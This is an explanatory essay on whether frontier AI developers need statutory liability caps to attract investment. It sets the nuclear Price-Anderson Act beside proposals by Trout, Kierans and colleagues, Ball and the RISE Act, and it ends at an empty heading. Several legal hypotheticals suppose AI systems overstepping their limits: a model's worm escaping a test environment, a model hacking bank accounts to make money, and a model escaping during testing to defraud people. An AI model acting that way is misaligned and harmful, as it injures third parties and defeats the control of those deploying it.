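# Do frontier AI developers need a liability cap to attract investment?

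## What is a liability cap, and what is the infant-industry argument for one?

A liability cap is a statutory limit on the total damages a firm must pay for one event or class of events. The best-known American cap covers nuclear power. Congress adopted it in 1957, after companies told legislators they would leave the field if a single accident could ruin them. Some authors now propose similar limits for frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

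The usual defence of the nuclear cap is an infant-industry argument, the claim that a young industry deserves temporary public protection because it will later manage without it and repay the cost. Frontier AI is also a young industry, and some of the harms people fear from it could be very large. But its leading firms have raised very large sums without a cap.

### How tort law makes a firm pay

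Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it for compensation, and the prospect of being sued gives firms a reason to take care. In the United States, state judges make most tort law case by case, and legislatures can change it by statute.

Courts mostly apply one of two liability standards. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The test prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a court would probably find a firm careless for skipping it. If a firm runs the test, takes other reasonable precautions, and the accident still happens, it owes nothing under negligence but the full $1 billion under strict liability. The test is still worth running under strict liability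 because it reduces the firm's expected liability by $10 million.

Tort law already reaches AI developers. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the duty of reasonable care is the default for a vast range of risky activities. A developer owes it to everyone whom its work foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. They give three cases in which a careless developer could plausibly have to pay:

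- Researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world.
- A user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts.
- A company releases a model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal builds a worm with it.

A strict liability claim is less likely to succeed. Courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as storing explosives in a town, but they rarely add to the list, and they usually decline to apply it to a manufacturer that no longer controls the dangerous object. Product liability law, which in many states is partly strict, could also apply if courts came to treat AI systems as products. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, the most common view appeared to be that software does not count as a product when it is not part of a physical one.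 They found little or no case law on general-purpose models, and they expected states to differ over when a developer must pay for a third party's misuse, much as they have over gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings.

No statute caps what a frontier AI developer would owe under these rules, but there are practical limits. Judges sometimes hold that "enormous" liability would be unfair and find a way to narrow it. Claimants can also collect only from a firm's reachable assets, meaning whatever they could obtain from it in practice, including through bankruptcy. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are smaller than the damages it could owe, which would leave part of those damages unpaid.

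Congress may change the rules. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would place a duty of care on AI firms, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A House Democrat's October draft would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. After winning both chambers in November, Democrats were preparing further bills on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

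### Caps, limited liability, immunity and safe harbours

People often confuse a liability cap with three other kinds of legal protection. A hypothetical case shows how they differ. A developer carelessly causes $80 billion of harm and has $50 billion in assets that could be taken to pay damages.

**Shareholders' limited liability** is the company-law rule that owners can lose only what they invested. It applies to nearly every corporation, whether or not there is a liability cap. In the example, claimants take the company's $50 billion and the shares become worthless, but $30 billion of harm goes uncompensated because claimants can't pursue the shareholders for it.

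**A liability cap** protects the company itself. If a company has $50 billion and its liability is capped at $10 billion, claimants collect $10 billion, the company keeps $40 billion, and the shareholders still own a working business. A cap can operate alongside the limited liability that company law gives shareholders. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a study by Congress's audit office, looked at nuclear plants owned by limited liability companies, whose owners have both company law's protection and the statutory cap.

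**Immunity from suit** removes the claim altogether, so the developer pays nothing and keeps its $50 billion. The nuclear statute, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957), treated immunity and a cap as different things. It capped liability and also let the licensing commission make applicants give up any immunity they had under federal or state law.

**A safe harbour** protects a firm from some lawsuits if it meets a stated standard. The developer in the example would pay nothing if it had followed the standard and $50 billion if it had not. Its liability would depend on its conduct, whereas an ordinary cap protects careless firms as well as careful ones. Safe harbours need legislation because courts by default treat compliance with regulation as necessary, but not sufficient, for avoiding liability.

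### The Price-Anderson Act, layer by layer

The 1957 statute is known as the Price-Anderson Act, after Representative Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson. Its stated aims were to protect the public and to encourage an atomic energy industry. The act arranges payments in layers and caps the total.

The bottom layer is private insurance. The operator of a large reactor must buy as much liability cover as private insurers will sell. In 1957 that was about $60 million. It is now $500 million for each site, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million a year. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the federal body that licenses reactors.)

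In 1975, Congress added an industry pool to supplement the operators' own insurance. The pool holds no money until an accident at any member's reactor causes damages that exceed that operator's insurance. Every operator of a large reactor then owes a payment called a retrospective premium. The original maximum was $5 million per reactor. The regulation in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026), sets it at $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, of which no more than $24,714,000 can fall due in one year, so a full assessment would take seven annual instalments. Each operator must show every year that it could pay, for instance with a letter of credit or evidence of cash flow. If an operator defaults, the NRC can pay in its place and take a lien on its property.

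The cap is the sum of these layers. The pool has 95 members: 94 working reactors and one retired unit that still takes part. At $158.0 million each, their retrospective premiums total $15.0 billion, and the $500 million of private insurance brings the cap to $15.5 billion. A court can add a 5% surcharge to the premiums if the money looks likely to run out, which raises the limit to about $16.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the same totals, and the NRC's figure is "more than $16 billion". Because the cap depends on the size of the pool, it falls by more than $150 million each time a reactor leaves. Congress would have to decide on any compensation above the cap, and the Act names no source for the money.

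Instead of an industry pool, the original Act had a federal indemnity, a promise by the government to pay damages that the operator owed. The government would pay up to $500 million beyond the $60 million of private insurance, and liability was capped at the combined $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 prices. Operators paid a small annual fee for the indemnity, $30 per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, or about $90,000 for a large reactor, according to *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, a 1990 note in a Columbia University law journal. At $90,000 a year per reactor, the government would break even only if an accident that used up the whole indemnity happened no more than once in about 5,600 reactor-years.

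The government indemnity then shrank as private insurance and the pool replaced it. *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (Hanson, 2021) records the NRC chairman's approval of a draft report to Congress that traces the change. From 1965, each extra dollar of required private cover reduced the government's share by a dollar. The pool sped up the decline. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the pool's $400 million and the $160 million of private insurance added up to $560 million, and the federal share for large reactors fell to zero. The older arrangement remains for reactors below 100 megawatts, where the limit is still $560 million and the government covers most of it.

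| Source of payment | 1957 | 1978 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $140 million | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | none | $315 million (63 reactors at $5 million) | $15.0 billion (95 reactors at $158.0 million) |
| Federal indemnity, large reactors | $500 million | $105 million | none |
| Cap on liability | $560 million | $560 million | $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with the surcharge |

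Two further rules help claimants. The first is a form of channeling. Full channeling places all legal liability for an event on one party and frees its suppliers and partners. Under the looser American version, suppliers can still be legally liable, but the operator's insurance and indemnity cover them too, so an injured person can claim against the operator. The second rule, which dates from 1966, requires operators to waive most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation. Claimants then have to show only their injury, the amount of their loss and the causal link to the radioactive material, which amounts to strict liability.

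Claims under the Act have never reached the cap or required money from the industry pool. The largest set of claims came from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and private insurers settled them for about $71 million, including legal costs.

### The argument for a cap, and the rival reading

The fullest short statement of the case for the nuclear cap comes from the U.S. Supreme Court, which upheld the Act in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* in 1978. Put in general terms, the infant-industry argument has five premises:

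1. The new industry would bring the public large benefits.
2. It carries a tail risk, that is, a risk of very large losses that are very unlikely in any one year. Those losses could exceed what any firm in the industry could pay.
3. Insurers will not cover losses of that size, because they have no record from which to price them and too few customers among whom to spread them.
4. Firms, their suppliers and their investors will therefore stay out while liability is unlimited.
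5. The difficulty will pass. As the industry builds a safety record, insurers will learn to price the risk and the protection can end.

The conclusion is that the state should limit liability for a time.

In the 1950s industry and government experts told Congress that a disaster was extremely unlikely. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the potential liability still "dwarfed" what the industry and its insurers could absorb, and that company spokesmen had said they would have to withdraw unless their liability was limited. How far Congress should have believed them is a historical question. The statute made the protection temporary by offering the indemnity only for licences issued before August 1967. Congress has since extended the scheme repeatedly, most recently to the end of 2065. The 1990 note quotes the original idea of a "temporary, catalytic measure" to criticize the scheme for having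 become permanent.

The fourth premise may hold for some AI firms but not others, depending on what else they own. Limited liability already means that shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. But an electric utility that built a reactor in 1957 was putting its whole existing business at risk, and a company that supplied valves or engineering was risking everything it owned for one contract. A start-up that owns little besides the risky project has less to lose.

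The rival reading starts from the fact that a cap changes who bears the cost of an accident without reducing the damage. If an accident at one American reactor did $40 billion of damage, private insurance would pay $0.5 billion, the pool $15.0 billion and the surcharge about $0.75 billion. Victims would bear the remaining $23.7 billion or so, receiving about 41 cents for each dollar of loss, unless Congress voted to make up the difference with taxpayers' money. Either way, the public would bear the losses above the cap. Because the cap applies to the accident as a whole, each victim's share also depends on how many other people were hurt, so people living near a reactor close to a city have less protection per head than those near a remote one.

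A federal district court took this view in 1977 and struck the Act down. It found that the limit had no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged irresponsibility about safety, and made accident victims pay for something that benefited all of society. The Congressional Research Service describes critics who similarly argue that protection against the worst losses is an unjustified subsidy that makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is.

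The earlier example shows how a cap could make a firm less responsible. Under strict liability without a cap, a $2 million test reduced the firm's expected damages by $10 million. With a $100 million cap, the same test would reduce them by only $1 million, which is less than the test costs, so liability alone would no longer give the firm a reason to run it.

The Supreme Court reversed the ruling, answering that the cap did not change the strict licensing of reactors and that a utility would lose heavily in any accident, perhaps to the point of bankruptcy. Those are good answers for reactors, but they apply poorly to AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any American regulation of frontier AI development in 2024, and a power to block unsafe models was still only a proposal in the autumn of 2026. A developer may also suffer no damage to its own data centres when its model helps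 a stranger attack a hospital's network. The Court was also testing only whether Congress had acted arbitrarily or irrationally, which is a much lower bar than whether the cap was good policy.

The Court's other answer has more force outside the nuclear case. It reasoned that without the Act, victims would have to sue a utility or a parts maker whose money might soon run out. An assured fund that paid without proof of fault was a fair exchange for an unlimited claim against such a firm. But the Court was comparing the whole Act with no Act at all. The money for victims comes from the insurance, the pool and, in the early decades, the indemnity. Congress could have required all of these and still left operators liable for any remaining damage, unless the companies would then have refused to build. The argument needs its fourth premise to show that they would have.

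## Why were caps said to be necessary for nuclear investment?

The claim that a liability cap made nuclear investment possible assumes that an accident could be very large, that insurers would cover only a small part of the damage, and that companies would have stayed out without a cap. Good evidence from the time supports the first two assumptions, but the third rests mostly on the companies' own statements.

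### How large the loss could be

People usually cite a figure of $7 billion in property damage. It comes from *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, a study finished in March 1957 and better known as WASH-740, which estimated the effects of the worst accidents at a typical reactor with a heat output of 500 megawatts. Brookhaven National Laboratory helped prepare the study for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then both promoted and licensed reactors.

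*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, describes the hypothetical accidents. The imaginary plant stood about 30 miles from a major city and had run for 180 days, long enough for radioactive material to build up. In the worst of three cases, half of that material escaped into the air. Depending mainly on the weather, this would have killed between zero and 3,400 people, injured up to 43,000, and caused between $500,000 and about $7 billion (roughly $60 billion in 2019 prices) of property damage. The researchers called their numbers rough approximations and added that an even worse combination of conditions was imaginable.

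In June 1956, nine months before WASH-740, the AEC had given Congress a much lower estimate of between $180 million and $900 million in damage from a complete release at a plant producing 200 megawatts of electricity. Companies had already been asking for protection since 1954, and WASH-740 strengthened their case.

Some experts refused to guess how likely such an accident was. Others put the chance of a major release outside the containment building at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, but the study warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". If these estimates were right, the average damage was small. An accident causing $7 billion of damage would average $70,000 per reactor per year at the highest estimate and $7 at the lowest. But one accident could ruin a company, and nobody could show that the estimates were right.

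### What insurers would cover

In October 1955 insurers thought they could offer about $25 million of liability cover for each plant. By the following May they had formed three pools, two of shareholder-owned companies and one of mutual companies, which together could offer $60 million to $65 million. Mazuzan and Walker report that no other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million. But $60 million was less than 1% of the worst loss estimated in WASH-740.

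The pools' prices also show that they relied little on the experts' odds. They quoted $250,000 a year for Dresden, a large plant that General Electric was building in Illinois for the utility Commonwealth Edison. Each extra million dollars of cover cost less than the one before, but never less than $1,000 a year for a power reactor. At $1,000 a year for $1 million of cover, an insurer would break even, before expenses and profit, if it expected to pay out once in 1,000 years. That rate is 100 times the experts' most pessimistic estimate for a major release. The real price was probably lower, because the pools promised to return a large part of the premiums after ten years if losses stayed small, but they were still charging extra for their uncertainty about the risk.

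### What the companies told Congress

In 1954, when Congress was about to let private firms own reactors, Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, warned that damage from a reactor accident could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurance company. Until then the government had owned all reactors and carried its own risk. The new law left the risk with private owners and required them to protect the government against claims arising from the nuclear fuel it leased to them.

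By March 1957 he was blunter, telling Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that work on Dresden would stop if Congress did not act that session. All of General Electric's civilian reactor contracts had clauses that would halt work if the company could not get liability protection. A vice president of Westinghouse, the other leading reactor maker, gave a similar warning about a test reactor in Pennsylvania. *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (McMillan, 1977), the trial court ruling that struck the Act down, quotes his testimony and that of several utilities. In the Supreme Court opinion reversing that ruling, Chief Justice Burger described the industry's position in 1956 and 1957 as a "categorical unwillingness" to take part without a limit on liability.

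The companies disagreed about how urgently they needed legislation. In 1955 Hudson Searing, president of Consolidated Edison of New York, said that the lack of insurance would not delay his company's reactor, because the risk would not arise for three or four years and he expected insurers to have found a solution by then. A year later he said that Consolidated Edison would build the reactor but would not put fuel in it until someone had solved the problem. When the AEC asked companies for their views in 1955, General Electric wanted legislation promptly, while Westinghouse, Detroit Edison and Yankee Atomic were unsure and willing to wait. A panel appointed by the Joint Committee reported in January 1956 that a lack of insurance would not hold up much private work for another two or three years. The panel also called a federal insurance programme a threat to private atomic enterprise.

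The claim that investment required a cap was briefly tested in July 1956, when the first Price-Anderson bill failed to reach a vote. Industry representatives then assured the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, that the delay would not impede their reactor programmes, but later that year they again said they could not carry the uninsured risk. Strauss told Republican leaders that companies were still investing "in the confident belief that the bill would pass".

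These statements can be reconciled, because a reactor without fuel can't cause a nuclear accident. A company could sensibly start building without protection if it expected to have it before start-up. But the companies also had a reason to exaggerate, since they risked little by threatening to leave and could gain something valuable. Representative Chet Holifield, a Democrat on the Joint Committee, complained that firms that had campaigned for private ownership were "suddenly becoming a little coy". General Electric's contract clauses are better evidence than the speeches, since the company had written them into deals with its own customers. Even those clauses would have carried little risk if both sides expected Congress to act.

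The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had no independent way to check whether the industry would proceed without government cover. Its staff advised in early 1956 that the decision should depend on that question, which in practice meant asking the industry. According to AEC minutes from around that time, the general counsel, William Mitchell, explained that the staff had drafted a bill "on the assumption" that the commissioners thought protection beyond private insurance was necessary.

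### Protection did not have to mean a cap

The companies wanted someone else to bear the uninsured losses, and that could be the government rather than the victims. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) preferred an indemnity, and according to its minutes, its own bill offered an unlimited one, under which the government would have paid all damages above the private insurance. This would have protected companies as much as a cap did and compensated victims in full. The AEC's staff argued that any ceiling would be arbitrary and might leave the public without full compensation.

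Congress chose a ceiling mainly for budgetary reasons. Senator Anderson doubted that Congress would pass what he called "a blank check". Mazuzan and Walker found that James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, had no hard evidence for a realistic number and suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. But an indemnity that stopped at $500 million would have left companies liable for any damage beyond that, and at a meeting in March 1956 utilities and reactor makers had said that only complete indemnification would be enough. Anderson's bill therefore limited their liability to the insurance and the indemnity combined. WASH-740 appeared a year after Ramey and Anderson had settled on $500 million. Congress kept the figure, although the resulting cap of $560 million was only 8% of the worst loss the study estimated.

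The 1950s testimony is therefore evidence that companies wanted relief from uninsured losses, but it is much weaker evidence that total compensation for victims had to be capped.

### Four conditions for a cap to be needed

A more general version of the nuclear argument can be tested against other industries. A cap, or some equally strong protection, is needed to attract investment if four conditions hold together:

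1. The possible loss exceeds the firm's worth.
2. Insurance covers only a small part of the loss.
3. Expected returns are too low to pay for bearing the rest.
4. Investors have a safer way to earn the same return.

If the first condition fails, an accident is expensive but the firm survives it. If the second fails, the firm can buy insurance. When both hold, shareholders could lose their whole investment, but people often accept that risk if the likely profits are high enough. The third and fourth conditions determine whether shareholders will accept it here.

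A hypothetical utility in 1957 has shares worth $300 million and is thinking of building a $50 million reactor. Its regulator sets electricity prices so that the utility earns 6% a year on whatever plant it builds.

**The possible loss exceeds the firm's worth.** The worst case in WASH-740, $7 billion, is 23 times the value of this utility, and the AEC's highest estimate from 1956, $900 million, is three times its value. Searing argued in 1955 that Consolidated Edison was large enough to take substantial risks that might deter smaller companies, but no utility could have paid $7 billion.

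**Insurance covers only a small part of the loss.** If a utility had $60 million of insurance, an accident that did $360 million of damage would use up the insurance and then the utility's entire value. The shareholders would be risking their coal plants, power lines and customers for a project that made up a sixth of the company.

**Expected returns are too low to compensate investors for the uninsured risk.** The reactor would earn $3 million a year. Investors who shared the insurers' caution would have found that too low, while those who trusted the experts would not. At the experts' odds of one in 100,000 a year, the risk of losing $300 million would cost shareholders a trivial $3,000 a year on average. At one in 1,000, the odds implied by the insurers' lowest price, it would cost $300,000, or a tenth of the reactor's earnings. If insurers had been willing to cover the remaining $6.94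 billion at that price, the premium would have been about $6.9 million a year, more than twice what the reactor would earn.

**Investors have a safer way to earn the same return.** This condition applied most clearly. The utility could earn the same 6% from a coal plant without risking a nuclear accident. Because the regulator set prices according to costs, a successful reactor would not have earned shareholders any extra profit to offset even a tiny chance of losing the company.

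Many suppliers also had safer business elsewhere. McMillan quotes evidence from 1975, when the Act was up for renewal. Duke Power reported that one equipment maker would leave the nuclear business and concentrate on its other markets if the Act lapsed. The machinery company Ingersoll-Rand said it would withdraw too.

### What the nuclear record can and cannot prove

By the 1970s, utilities were less certain that they needed the cap. An industry association told Congress in 1975 that some utilities would keep ordering reactors without the Act if they could afford to. William Lee, a Duke Power vice president, testified in 1976 that he would recommend going ahead without it, but he worried that investors and suppliers would not follow because they knew less about reactors than he did. Other witnesses said capital would cost more and suppliers would compete less, which would have made reactors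 more expensive but not necessarily impossible to build. The suppliers' fears were also an argument for full channeling of liability to the operator, which would have protected suppliers even if the operator's liability had no limit.

McMillan nevertheless found that the plants would not have been built or operated "but for" the Act, and Burger accepted the finding. The finding is weaker historical evidence than it seems. To have standing to sue, the local residents who brought the case had to show only a substantial likelihood that the plants they objected to depended on the Act. So opponents of nuclear power argued that the cap was indispensable, while the defendants, who wanted to keep it, argued that the residents lacked standing.

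Burger also declined to decide whether the government would have built reactors itself if private firms had stayed out. It might well have. In July 1956 the Senate passed a bill directing the AEC to build several prototype reactors, and the House sent it back to committee by only 203 votes to 191. So even if private firms would not have built reactors without a cap, the country might still have had nuclear power.

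The main evidence that caps were not necessary comes from Japan and from the other help that American buyers received. Japan's 1961 compensation law did not cap reactor operators' liability, and Japanese utilities went on to build more than 50 reactors. The law did free suppliers from liability and provide for state help after a very large accident, so operators had some protection. In the United States, the AEC gave financial assistance to some early plants. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse also sold reactors at fixed prices, which moved the risk of cost overruns from the utilities to the manufacturers. American orders surged after those contracts, several years after the cap took effect. The cap was therefore not enough by itself to bring in the orders, although they might still have depended on it.

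American data can't separate these influences, because every commercial reactor order after 1957 was placed with a cap in force. The companies never had to carry out their threats, because Congress passed the Act before the large private plants were ready for fuel and later renewed it before it expired. The record shows that a 1957 utility had good reason to want protection and that General Electric was prepared to stop work without it, but not whether a refusal by Congress would have ended private nuclear power, delayed it for a few years, or led the government to offer the unlimited indemnity that the AEC had first proposed.

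## Who proposes limits on AI developers' liability, and on what grounds?

In the 1950s, companies demanded liability protection, saying they would not run nuclear reactors without it. The most detailed proposal to cap AI developers' liability comes instead from an independent researcher, Cristian Trout, who wants a cap mainly so that insurers can cover the risk. Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they meet safety standards or publish information about their models. Some proponents worry about slowing innovation, but their main arguments would apply even if investors needed no encouragement. By contrast, the liability bills that members of Congress put forward in autumn 2026 would make developers easier to sue.

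### Trout's cap and compulsory insurance

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that developers have strict, exclusive and limited liability to third parties for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, and that they be required to insure against it. These are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He leaves the exact definition to lawmakers, who could base it on a sum of money, a kind of technical failure, a kind of threat such as a biological weapon, or a kind of target such as critical infrastructure.

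Under strict liability, the developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or had failed to limit their own losses, but it would lose most other defences. Trout favours this rule mainly because the developer can usually prevent the harm most cheaply. A business that deploys a model can also help prevent accidents, but it can do less as models act more independently and as developers know more about them than their customers do.

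Exclusive liability, or full channeling, would let claimants sue the developer but not the cloud company that hosted the model or the business that deployed it. This goes further than the American rule for nuclear suppliers.

Trout argues that insurance should be compulsory because developers are partly judgment-proof. A firm with $50 billion in reachable assets has little financial reason to treat a $200 billion accident as worse than a $50 billion one. He adds that compulsory cover stops the safest firms from leaving the insurance pool, since their exit would raise premiums for the rest. He also expects insurers to act as private regulators.

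His last reason is the "winner's curse", the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and overpay. Suppose three developers each face a risk that will cost $100 million a year on average, but they estimate it at $50 million, $100 million and $200 million. The firm with the lowest estimate will probably spend the least on safety and expand the fastest, so the market leader is likely to be a company that underestimates the danger. With insurance, each firm would face an annual premium instead of relying on its own guess.

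### Trout's reasons for the cap

Trout's first reason is insurability. An insurer can't sensibly promise to pay an unlimited amount, and a cap fixes the most it could lose. Exclusive liability, under which only the developer can be liable, also helps. Without it, one event could produce claims against the developer, its cloud provider and its customers. If the same insurers covered all of them, they would have to hold money back for the overlap. With exclusive liability, insurers can commit all of their capacity to the developer's policy.

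But insurability requires a limit only on what the insurer pays, and the developer can still be liable for more. American states that require car insurance set a minimum amount of cover, and a driver who causes more damage than their policy covers still owes the rest. Congress could likewise require AI developers to buy a fixed amount of insurance and leave them liable for any damages above it. Trout needs a further reason to excuse them from that liability.

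He also argues that without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive and would discourage responsible innovation. Suppose an AI accident that does $1 trillion of damage has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. An insurer that set premiums equal to its average loss would charge $200 million a year for $200 billion of cover and $1 billion a year for full cover. The actual difference would probably be larger, because insurers charge extra for uncertainty.

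This is the closest Trout comes to an investment argument, but it works only if developers must insure their whole liability. A developer with no such insurance would pay $200 million a year more under his capped scheme than now. Trout also does not seem especially worried about keeping the market open to new firms. He accepts that liability creates barriers to entry, and cites scholars who expect the industry to produce natural monopolies anyway.

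A third reason for a limit is that developers facing very high liability may reduce their expected damages by doing less of the risky activity rather than by taking more care. Trout thinks a cap far above about $200 billion would mostly lead firms to do less, because spending on safety probably doesn't respond much to liability at that level. He offers $200 billion as an example and does not derive it.

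Suppose a developer could halve the risk of the trillion-dollar accident by spending $300 million a year on safety. With a $200 billion cap, this would save the developer only $100 million a year in expected damages, so it would not be worth the money. With a $1 trillion cap, it would save $500 million a year and be worthwhile. (This assumes that the developer could pay the damages or that its insurer would cut the premium to match the lower risk.) Trout is in effect predicting that few safety measures would be worthwhile under the higher cap but not the lower one. He gives no evidence for this, and care and activity are hard to separate in AI. A developer that delays a release for three months of testing is both taking more care and reducing its activity.

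Trout's fourth reason is that frontier AI may bring large benefits to people who do not pay the developer for them. Suppose that releasing a model would earn the developer $600 million a year and give other people benefits worth $1 billion, while the expected damage is also $1 billion. Society would gain $600 million overall, but a developer liable for all the damage would lose $400 million and would not release the model. A $200 billion cap would cut its expected liability to $200 million, leaving it with a $400 million profit.

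If other people gain only $200 million, however, society loses $200 million a year, but the developer still earns $400 million under the cap and releases the model anyway. The argument therefore depends on the size of the outside benefits, which Trout does not estimate. A government could also encourage those benefits by paying for them directly, for example by buying AI services for hospitals, without reducing what developers owe for accidents.

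The obvious objection to any cap is moral hazard, where a firm protected from losses takes less care to avoid them. Trout replies that a firm's solvency already limits what it can lose. A developer with $50 billion in reachable assets would lose all of them in a $200 billion accident, with or without a $200 billion liability cap. A cap set well above the firm's solvency would therefore give it no new reason to be careless, and compulsory insurance would give victims far more than the firm could pay by itself. This argument fails if a developer's reachable assets grow past the cap.

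Trout's answer to the moral hazard objection also makes his cap a poor tool for attracting investors. Shareholders already have limited liability, so a cap higher than the total assets claimants could take from the company would not change what shareholders lose in a disaster. It could save them money only by lowering a premium that Trout's own scheme would require. To protect the value of their shares, the cap would have to be lower than those assets, and then Trout's answer would fail.

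If the scheme required developers to insure their liability up to a $200 billion cap, each would need 400 times the $500 million of private cover that a nuclear site carries. Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity and envisages state support for risks they cannot cover at all.

### Caps as a reward for safety

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, also take the Price-Anderson Act as a model. They propose that developers document how they look for and manage risks, and that a federal body certify the results. They expect political resistance to compulsory certification, so they suggest that a liability cap could persuade developers to adopt strict standards voluntarily. This incentive would work on a rich company as well as on one struggling to raise money, so it is not an argument that developers need a cap to attract investment.

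A liability cap that AI developers could earn by meeting a voluntary safety standard would be a new kind of policy, and the history of nuclear power gives it little support. Reactor operators accepted strict safety rules because they needed a federal licence to run a reactor at all, not to earn a cap. Operators of large reactors also had to buy insurance.

Kierans and colleagues also use nuclear law to support a rule that would increase developers' liability. A nuclear operator that fails to secure its plant remains liable for harm that an intruder causes, and they argue that AI companies should likewise remain responsible for harm from their systems even when someone else misuses them.

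### Ball's safe harbour

Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI policy, takes almost the opposite view of misuse. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes a safe harbour for developers that choose to join a certification scheme:

1. A legislature sets up a government commission to license private standards bodies. Each must have technical and legal expertise and be independent of the industry.
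2. A developer can choose one of these bodies, which audits it about once a year against published safety and security standards.
3. A certified developer is protected from all tort liability for harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it stops meeting the standards, or if its conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission can revoke a standards body's licence for negligence, and every developer that the body had certified then loses its protection.

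Ball's safe harbour does not cover accidents in which the developer loses control of its own model. If a model escaped during testing and defrauded people, the developer could still be liable.

He compares AI with other general-purpose services. People defrauded by telephone can't sue the phone company, and he thinks suing an electricity company because a customer misused its power would make equally little sense. His argument is about who is responsible for a crime, so it would apply equally to a developer with unlimited funds. The comparison has limits, because AI developers, unlike phone companies, train their products to refuse some dangerous requests.

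Ball also has practical reasons. He expects competing private bodies to keep up with the technology better than a government agency would, and he fears that a central regulator would attract lobbying from every industry that AI threatens. Like the defenders of the nuclear cap, he describes his scheme as temporary, but he expects it to end when society understands advanced AI well enough to choose a more permanent system.

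Courts can find an entire industry's normal practice careless. Kierans and colleagues recount a 1932 case in which the court found a tugboat's owners careless for not fitting a working radio receiver. Most tugs did not have one either, but a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Ball's safe harbour would prevent such a finding against a certified developer in a misuse case unless the developer's conduct amounted to gross negligence. The quality of the private standards would therefore matter a great deal, and the bodies writing them would be competing for the developers' business.

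Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the safe harbour to smaller harms, such as incidents causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, the law could presume that the developer took reasonable care and let claimants prove otherwise, or remove the protection altogether. This is the reverse of a cap, because it would protect a firm from small losses and leave it exposed to the largest.

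The table shows how much claimants would receive from a certified developer with $50 billion in reachable assets. It assumes that the developer was careless but not grossly so, and that a court would hold it liable under ordinary tort law. Trout's row also assumes that insurance covers the whole $200 billion and that the smallest case falls outside his special rules.

| Rule | Customer misuse, $300 million of harm | Customer misuse, $80 billion of harm | Model escapes in testing, $80 billion of harm |
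|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort law | $300 million | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $10 billion cap, no insurance | $300 million | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Ball's safe harbour, no threshold | nothing | nothing | $50 billion |
| Ball's safe harbour, removed above $500 million | nothing | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Trout's $200 billion cap, fully insured | $300 million | $80 billion | $80 billion |

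Victims of the largest accidents do best under Trout's capped scheme, because the insurance pays them more than the developer's total assets. If the harm comes from misuse, they do worst under a safe harbour without a threshold. The presence of a cap is therefore a poor guide to how generous a proposal is to developers.

### Legislation that would shield developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in 2025. The bill would give AI developers a safe harbour from lawsuits if they list their training data and evaluation methods. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), it was the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield with a duty to disclose how developers train and specify their models.

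This condition is easier to check than Ball's, because anyone can see whether a developer has published its evaluation methods, while his scheme needs an auditor. But publication doesn't show that the methods were good or that the model did well when tested. The bill gives developers legal protection in exchange for information, and any case for that exchange doesn't depend on whether they have trouble raising capital.

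A 2026 bill in Illinois, SB 3444, would also limit developers' liability, and OpenAI reportedly supported it. Such support is weak evidence that a developer needs the protection to attract investment, since almost any company would rather face fewer lawsuits. The nuclear companies' testimony was weak evidence for the same reason.

### The $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's draft bill

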